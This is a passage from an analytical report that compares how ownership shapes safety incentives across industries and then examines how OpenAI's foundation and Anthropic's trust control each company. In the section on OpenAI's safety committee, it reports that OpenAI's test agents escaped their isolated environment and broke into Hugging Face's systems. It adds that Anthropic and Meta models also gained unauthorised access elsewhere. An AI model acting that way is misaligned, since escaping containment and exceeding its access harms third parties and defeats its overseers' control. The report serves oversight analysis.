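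The sales also changed how a reactor earned money, and Hausman's explanation relies mainly on this change rather than the change of owner. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so the new owner lost a large profit every day it was shut down. Good maintenance kept the plant both safe and open. A utility lost less from a shutdown because regulators set its prices to cover its costs.

Nursing homes had no comparable reason to be careful. Government programmes provide 75% of the average home's revenue, at daily rates that don't depend on quality. In earlier research, patients hardly responded to published ratings. Admissions rose by about 3% after buyouts even as ratings fell. The fall came entirely from homes that got a larger share of their revenue from Medicare than the median home did.

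Competition may have helped where families had more choice of nursing home. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing in competitive local markets and reduced it in markets that a few homes dominated.

Hausman doesn't conclude that profit can replace regulation. The law limits owners' liability for a nuclear disaster, so they don't pay its full cost. The argument about lost profits also holds only if a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant. American reactor owners also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the institute's inspections affect what owners pay the industry's mutual insurer. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

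### When the owner is a government

A threat of fines or closure may have less effect on a public body than on a company. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tested this with two American environmental laws that apply to both. For the Clean Air Act, it used the records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covered 2010 to 2013 and used 4,277 water systems that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these systems.

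Researchers compared public and private sites in the same state and year, and adjusted for features such as size, past violations and local poverty. Public owners broke the rules more often and, at least under the Clean Air Act, paid fines less often.

| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | About 1 percentage point more likely, or 9% of the average rate | Unlikely |
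| Serious breach of air rules | About 1 percentage point more likely, or 20% of the average rate | Unlikely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health rules | 0.02 more per year, or 14% of the average | Unlikely |
| Missed water tests, late reports and similar breaches | 0.18 more per year, or 29% of the average | Unlikely |
| Any sanction after a breach of air rules | About 1% less likely | Quite possibly |
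| Fine after a breach of air rules | About 20% less likely | Unlikely |
| Formal action after a breach of water rules | About 3% less likely | Quite possibly |

Konisky and Teodoro put less weight on chance as an explanation for the gaps than the last column suggests, because their data cover almost every site and every recorded breach. Even so, most of the gaps are small. About 5% of the plants and hospitals were in serious breach of the air rules in a given year, so public ownership meant a rate of roughly 6% instead of 5%.

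The difference in missed tests and late reports is more informative. A water system can breach a health limit because its river is dirty, but managers are usually to blame when it doesn't take its samples.

Part of the explanation is that a private owner can often pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Public bodies are also harder to punish, because a fine on a city's waterworks takes money from the residents the law protects, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply. Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative battles over its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

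This study isolates the effect of ownership less well than the studies of nursing homes and reactors, because it doesn't follow sites as they move from one kind of owner to another. Governments often serve people and places that companies avoid, and adjusting for local poverty may not fully account for this. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large air polluter to the analysis, the difference between public and private owners could have been due to chance.

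The private group probably also includes many nonprofits. Konisky and Teodoro classify every hospital as either public or private, and Gupta and colleagues note that fewer than a third of American hospitals are for-profit. For hospitals, the comparison is better evidence of the drawbacks of government ownership than of the merits of profit.

### Pay and jobs when workers own the firm

Italy has more worker-owned firms than any other market economy. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared them with conventional firms, using records that linked workers to their employers from 1982 to 1994. Wages in the cooperatives were 14% lower on average and varied more, while the number of jobs varied less. When business is bad, members of a cooperative apparently tend to accept lower pay, whereas a conventional firm would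 dismiss people.

The 14% figure may partly reflect who joins cooperatives. Wages may also understate what members earn, since members share the profits. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) addresses both problems by comparing Italian firms whose employees bought a majority stake with similar firms that also went through a restructuring but kept conventional owners. Worker ownership reduced base wages by 9%. Total pay, including profit payments, rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

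The workers exchanged part of a fixed wage for a share of uncertain profits, which is risky for someone with no savings. On average, they were about as well off as before. The main weakness of this evidence is that all these firms were restructuring, and people who buy their employer to save their jobs may accept lower wages than members of a thriving cooperative would.

American evidence is more favourable on pay. *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (Levine, 2024), a review for the state of California, concludes that worker ownership improves job quality and that productivity is at least as high as in conventional firms. It also reports fewer layoffs and lower staff turnover. Staffing cooperatives, which supply workers to other businesses, told the researchers that they paid more than their competitors, sometimes twice as much.

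But the wage evidence in Levine's summary comes from interviews and from a study that compared members' pay with what they earned in their previous jobs. People often change jobs for better pay, so that comparison is a weaker test than Benveniste's. The Italian and American findings agree much more closely on job security than on pay.

Levine also found limits to worker ownership in outsourced work. Staffing cooperatives often have only 5 to 15 worker-owners, who work at different sites on short contracts and so rarely form the close groups in which worker ownership does well. The cooperatives also compete with firms that pay less. Levine sees better prospects in long contracts with large clients, for services such as cleaning and office support, and in umbrella groups that share the cost of training, legal advice and payroll.

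### Accidents when workers own the mill

The evidence that worker ownership reduces workplace accidents is surprisingly weak, given that worker-owners both decide how fast the machines run and risk being injured by them. Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, studied ten plywood cooperatives and four conventional firms in the Pacific Northwest and found that the cooperatives had worse accident records. Grunberg attributed this to reporting, since the cooperatives tended to over-report accidents and the conventional firms tended to under-report them.

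In a later study, *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*, Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996) surveyed 1,285 people in the wood-products industry instead of using company records. Some worked in cooperatives or in firms with employee share plans, and others in conventional firms with or without a union. They called the results "disappointing for advocates of employee ownership". The survey relied on workers' own accounts, and workers who own part of their mill may describe it differently from those who don't.

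In *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, Kardas (1997) questioned the study's assumptions and reviewed other safety findings from Washington state and Canada. Palis and Kruse (2024) found that American workplaces with employee share plans tend to have fewer safety incidents than others of similar size in the same industry. Their evidence is preliminary, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to set up such plans.

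Giving control to the people at risk had no obvious effect on safety in these mills, where a large effect should have been easy to see. Owners who work in a mill also need its income, so they may accept dangers that an outsider would want to remove. The problem with accident reports also applies to AI. A developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, so a count of incidents partly measures openness.

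### How closely AI developers resemble these cases

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to matter most. It leaves out the cooperatives because the evidence on their safety is too mixed to explain.

| Case | Who can judge quality? | What does poor safety cost the owner? | Debt | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes under private equity | Patients and families, but poorly | Little, since daily payments don't depend on quality | Heavy | Varies by area | More deaths |
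| Reactors under independent producers | A specialist regulator | Lost profits during a shutdown | Not examined | Strong, on the price of electricity | No measurable harm |
| Publicly owned plants, hospitals and waterworks | Regulators, through tests and reports | Fines are less likely and closure is rarely realistic | Not examined | Often little | Somewhat more violations |

Like the reactor owners, AI developers have good reason to make their product reliable, because a model that keeps crashing or giving wrong answers loses customers. But an unsafe reactor usually has to stop selling electricity, while a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers can keep earning money from everyone else. For this kind of harm, AI is closer to the nursing homes, because the developer still gets paid. American AI developers also don't need an operating licence like a reactor's, so a regulator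 can't stop their sales by suspending one.

Anthropic also resembles the nursing homes in having large fixed payments. Its commitments to buy computing capacity from Google and Amazon fall due even in bad years, as ManorCare's rent did, though they aren't debt in the usual sense. They also make delaying a release more expensive. The comparison is imperfect because computing capacity helps Anthropic build better products, while ManorCare was paying for buildings it already had. Fixed costs are also less dangerous for a company whose revenue is growing quickly.

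Competition works differently in each industry. A reactor owner sells the same electricity as everyone else and gains nothing by being first. Unlike reactor owners, AI developers can win customers by releasing a better model a month before a rival, which gives them a reason to shorten testing. Competition among nursing homes seems to have improved staffing, which families can partly see when they visit. AI customers have no equally simple way to check on a developer's safety team.

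The comparison is weakest on the largest risks. The nursing-home and mill studies measure harm to patients and workers, not to outsiders. Reactors can harm outsiders, but Hausman could measure only minor events and had to assume that these rise and fall with the risk of a disaster. None of these studies covers a company that a nonprofit or a trust controls while outside investors share the profits, so they can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's structure works.

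Hausman's warning about ageing nuclear plants may apply to AI developers under any form of ownership. An owner who expects a reactor to close soon has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs. A developer that is running out of money, or is too far behind its rivals to catch up, would have the same reason to skip tests.

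## How a nonprofit controls OpenAI, and what that control has done

The studies of other industries left out companies that, like OpenAI, combine nonprofit control with outside investors. OpenAI has had this structure since 2019, so there is now a record of how the nonprofit has used its power.

### A charity that needed money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. Donors gave about $130 million, far less than it costs to train large models. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

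In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, run by the nonprofit, that could sell investors a claim on future profits. Under this "capped-profit" structure, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Microsoft became the main investor. By 2025 it had put in more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

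A cap this high hardly changes an investor's incentives, because someone whose stake has grown 20-fold still gains from every extra dollar of profit. The cap mattered mainly because it determined who would get the money if AGI made OpenAI richer than any company before it.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors made the decision, and they said publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had clear legal authority to dismiss him. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

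Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many of the staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

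The board gave the staff almost no explanation, so loyalty to Altman and anger at the directors may have mattered as much as money, and the evidence doesn't show that the share sale defeated the nonprofit. Nor did the board say that it had acted over safety. The episode does show that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff can leave together and a company with plenty of computing power will hire them.

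### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health and education. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise capital.

State attorneys general oversee charities. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its conversion plan after both attorneys general pressed it to. It completed the revised conversion on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

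A coalition of critics had campaigned against the original plan. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | It managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's vote | It appoints the directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
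| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |

Not For Private Gain calls the result a substantial improvement on the plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Taylor writes that no other structure in the industry represents a mission more strongly, and that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. He has a good case on the money, because the nonprofit's old claim would have paid it little until investors reached their caps. But the nonprofit has less control than it had before 2025. The control it still has is weak evidence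 for nonprofit ownership, since OpenAI itself proposed to end that control and two state officials preserved it.

The remaining 74% of the shares went to Microsoft, staff and other investors. OpenAI hasn't published the caps that applied to later investors, so it's hard to judge whether 26% was fair compensation for the nonprofit's old claim. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

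Whether the new terms leave the nonprofit better off depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old caps limited everyone else to $3 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion over its life, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old terms and would get $260 billion now. If OpenAI paid out $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $17 trillion and would now get $5.2 trillion. In this example, the new terms are better for the nonprofit as long as the total payout is below about $4 trillion.

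The warrant partly makes up for this. It entitles the foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the foundation would get. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. But the old claim had a similar drawback, since it paid out fully only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. A 15-year deadline also gives the foundation little reason to want a model released a month early.

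The nonprofit also lost the power to keep AGI off the market. Under the old contract, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology ended once OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The new terms give Microsoft access until 2032, including to any AGI models, and require an independent panel to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025).

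Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed all the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Earlier versions described AI that "safely" benefits humanity, while the current mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The change probably matters less than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI had used the shorter wording in its charter, a statement of principles, since 2018. The agreement with California also ties the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, whatever wording OpenAI uses elsewhere.

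### How the control works now

The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the conversion, and in a similar set of Delaware conditions. The foundation's power over the company's board comes from a special class of shares, Class N. With a two-thirds vote, the other shareholders can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the foundation chooses the replacements.

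On most matters, those directors have the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director couldn't defend skipping a safety test by saying the company needed the revenue.

The duty rules out profit as a reason to rush a release, but the mission is broad. A director could still sincerely believe that a quick release benefits humanity, because the model will help doctors or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions it classes as safety and security. For instance, the duty doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, which Not For Private Gain calls regrettable.

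The company must also publish its charter and use it as a guide. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. That promise would directly address the problem of a race, but it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

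The foundation exercises control mainly through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its own board. The SSC reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an approval right over actions related to safety and security. Neither this contract nor the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public, and the memorandum describes the power to halt only in relation to releases. It's therefore unclear how far the SSC could stop training, testing or internal use.

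The overlap between the two boards is the weakest point in the foundation's control. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors make up the company's entire board, so to dismiss that board, most of the foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves. The other two are Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

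The overlap also includes members of the committee. D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman were already on the SSC when Kolter joined in 2024, and all three were on both boards after the conversion. Altman was also on the committee when Kolter joined, but left it a month later.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and ensures that the mission and commercial success advance together. This is partly right, since directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it than outsiders would. But the argument depends on the mission and commercial success rarely conflicting, and the foundation's control matters most when they do. The memorandum's remedy is annual training for directors on their separate duties to each board.

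A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they aren't managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, lists business ties that it considers conflicts of interest. For example, D'Angelo and Altman own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Because of such ties, a director who takes nothing from the foundation's surplus can still gain when the company spends more, although this doesn't show that anyone made a bad safety decision.

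### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either could go to court if the foundation's directors neglected the mission, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California can also enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent.

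The foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. The attorney general can then hire experts at the foundation's expense. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available to meet it every quarter.

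These terms give the state information and time to sue, but no veto, and the memorandum sets no fines. Enforcement therefore depends on how much attention two elected officials give OpenAI. The public can still expect more oversight than at an ordinary PBC, where enforcement is up to the shareholders.

Musk, an early donor who had left the board in 2018, tried to enforce the original purpose himself. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. Musk v. OpenAI, which the court lists as Musk v. Altman, went to trial in spring 2026, and he lost in May because he had sued too late.

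A claim filed after the legal deadline fails however strong it is, so the verdict that Musk sued too late left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The attorneys general didn't settle that question either, because they agreed not to object in return for commitments. But OpenAI's directors had to testify under oath at the trial, and much of what the public knows about the SSC comes from their testimony.

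### The committee's record

Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback.

This is the best evidence so far that the foundation's control affects what OpenAI does. It would be stronger if outsiders knew which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A careful board at an ordinary company might also have asked for more tests, so the delays may not be due to nonprofit control. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it never asked for anything expensive.

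In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June and advised that the tests didn't need to stop. It found no public information on whether anyone told the SSC. After the attack, OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent safety incidents by early September, according to Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

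Either nobody told the committee about the warning signs, which made its powers useless when they were most needed, or it was told and apparently let the tests continue. Either would reflect badly on the SSC, but the incident isn't good evidence against nonprofit control in particular. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta, which have very different owners, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the attack, and the state sued OpenAI in November.

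The committee may lack the people to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff, although the foundation had hired people to make grants. As of September, the foundation had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

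His description fits the daily work, since the company employs the safety researchers, but it fits the agreement less well, because the foundation is supposed to check that work. If the foundation is short of staff, it can require the company to provide the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement. But nine of the 11 people on that board also run the company, so they would be making the demand of themselves.

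The agreements also required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. In July OpenAI instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation then announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, and put him on the SSC.

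Christiano's appointment meets the Delaware condition, which requires two directors who aren't on the company's board. California's condition requires one "current" foundation director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't qualify. But even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* counts the condition as met, and calls it the bare minimum.

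Christiano seems unlikely to be a lenient supervisor. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. On the day of his appointment, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wants developers to be judged by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can still verify little about the SSC because its main documents and decisions are private.

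The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a fully public report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. OpenAI had not published its first report by early September 2026, and there was still no sign of one in early December, more than 13 months after the conversion. Ebrahim notes that the board has a lot of freedom over what to report, but a report that listed the SSC's interventions and staff would answer several of the critics' questions.

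### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI might go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's June filing is confidential, so outsiders can't check what rights the foundation would have after the listing.

On paper, a stock market listing needn't weaken the foundation's control. The foundation keeps the sole right to appoint directors as long as it holds the Class N shares, and with narrow exceptions the company needs its written approval to create other shares that vote on directors. But the foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares. If the foundation agreed to a charter change that removed its right to appoint directors, California would get its 21 days' notice and would then have to decide whether to go to court.

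A listing could also make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the two-thirds vote counts every share and the foundation votes its 26% against removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. If new share sales cut the foundation's stake to 15%, that threshold would fall to about 78%. The shareholders still couldn't choose the replacements, but directors who want to keep their seats might pay more attention to the share price. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing.

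## How a trust and the founders control Anthropic

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, a body with a public mission chooses most of the directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds one share that gives it votes but no money. Its few trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic also gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on most other matters, so the trust and the founders now share control.

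A PBC's directors may put safety ahead of profit, but the law hardly requires them to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a complement to the company's PBC status. The trust adds a group of outsiders who can replace the directors, which the legal duty does not provide.

### Five classes of share

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of share. Only Class A was for sale.

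| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust (a single share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (a single share) | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
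| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The founders also own Class A shares, so they hold more than 50.1% of the votes in total.

Class N shares become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers would get votes, but only as part of the same 49.9%. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg. It received roughly 847 million of them, a twentieth of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund can spend money on good causes but has no say in how Anthropic builds its models.

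A majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F share. If they can't agree, the company that holds it for them must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders can decide the matter only when the founders are deadlocked. Selling new shares doesn't dilute Class F. It lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in that company for 90 days. With three founders left, two of them could direct more than half of the general votes.

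The founders' votes also don't depend on their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. This would reduce a holding worth about $20 billion at the offering price to about $4 billion, but it would not change the Class F votes.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile buyer would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. No buyer could elect a majority while the trust keeps its power, and the trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so this defence matters mainly if the trust has lost its power too.

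### How the trust works

The trust has five seats, and one was vacant in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They have no financial stake in the company, so they do not profit if a hasty release raises the share price.

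*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which the trustees must manage to achieve a purpose. Most trusts instead exist to benefit particular people, such as the grandchildren of whoever set them up. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important actions by the board, according to the same article. This gives them time to react but no veto. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples of such actions, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares.

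Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. It would normally have to do so through the directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

### Dismissing the chief executive or delaying a model

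Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive and one of its founders. The trustees can't do so themselves, but they elect four of the board's seven directors, enough to outvote the other three. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei and those four hesitated to dismiss him, the trustees could replace them with people who would.

The founders could not use their 50.1% to stop the trust's directors from removing Amodei as chief executive, because Class F shares carry no vote on those directors. They could keep him on the board, since they choose the other directors. To replace the chief executive, the founders would need at least one of the trust's directors to agree.

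Delaying a model is easier for the founders. Amodei and his managers decide when a model is ready, and they can hold it back without asking shareholders. Amazon, Google and the public could complain or sell their shares, but they couldn't vote the managers out. If the managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees would first have to find out about the problem, then persuade their directors to intervene or replace those directors. That could take too long to stop the release.

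The trust would lose its board majority if it left one of its four seats empty. According to loops, before the listing the chief executive could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust filled only three seats and all three directors voted to delay a model, the other three could vote to release it and Amodei would decide. A tied vote to dismiss him would fail.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, compares Anthropic with OpenAI in November 2023, when the board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but had to reinstate him within days. Anthropic's trustees could also be forced to back down if staff threatened to leave. The founders and employees together may also have the legal power to overrule the trust, a problem OpenAI's board didn't have.

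### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts differ on what it takes to override the trust, mainly because they describe different periods. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), Anthropic's older certificate of incorporation allowed two ways to do it. One involved 75% of the voting common stock that the founders held. The other required 85% of all voting power, so anyone with more than 15% could block it.

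Investors could therefore remove the trust if nearly all of them agreed. A law paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June treats this as a strength and calls Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's. The power to remove the trust is an advantage for people who want the mission's guardians to be accountable to someone, but a flaw for those who want protection from investors.

Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026. In the new version, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the agreement of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. But loops assumed that the separate trust agreement still let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

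Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, is the best guide to the period since the listing, and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The 85% figure is therefore the old rule, and the power to overrule the trust now belongs to people who work at Anthropic. Class E presumably exists partly for this purpose, since it gives employees votes on a few protected matters and nothing else.

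If Mowshowitz is right, the change protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it exposed to the managers it is meant to supervise. Employees are the remaining safeguard, because founders who wanted to abolish the trust to make more money would have to win over staff, many of whom may have joined for the mission. But if the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive, employees might well side with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman.

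### What the trust has done

Most of the trust's known actions are board appointments. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes in a review of the trust's influence that this gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. The trust had also chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and, according to loops, Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

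The majority lasted only until May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, so for about five months its directors were three of the six on the board, and the chief executive had the casting vote. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

This is some evidence against the view that the trust is a vigilant check on management, but it doesn't prove that the trust is weak. Good candidates without conflicts of interest are hard to find when so many companies buy or sell AI, and the trustees may not have expected a dispute.

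The trust also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model the company offers only to selected organisations. This is the closest there is to a known case of the trust influencing safety. But it doesn't show that the trust could have forced the decision, and Anthropic's managers may have wanted a limited release anyway. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the trust blocked a release that managers wanted.

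Outsiders would struggle to find such a case even if it existed. The trust doesn't have to make public filings about its trust agreement. In early October that agreement was still unpublished, and so was a separate Voting Agreement. The Voting Agreement seems to bind the trust and might affect which directors it appoints. loops hoped that both would be published with the listing, and argued that a company with a duty to humanity should publish them regardless.

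### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, argues that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Its main concern is that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that outsiders could not read. Since the listing, public shareholders have had little chance of doing this, but the founders and employees may now be able to.

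Another objection in the essay is that groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because someone needs the right to sue trustees who neglect their duties, and a trust without beneficiaries has nobody who would naturally do so.

Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support him. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields trustees should have expertise in, yet the four trustees are known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics. The members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. By contrast, an AI professor chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and an alignment researcher sits on it.

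Whether this matters depends on what the trust is for. Someone who has run a large institution may be very good at choosing directors and standing up to a chief executive. But neither the trustees nor the directors on the safety committee could easily tell whether a model's tests were thorough, so they would have to rely on Anthropic's own staff or hire outside experts.

### Do the founders have too much power?

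The founders had no extra votes before 2026. Anthropic had to ask its shareholders to approve the new voting arrangement, The Information reported in September in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The arrangement was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to two unnamed sources cited in August by Weinberg and Pau (2026) in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

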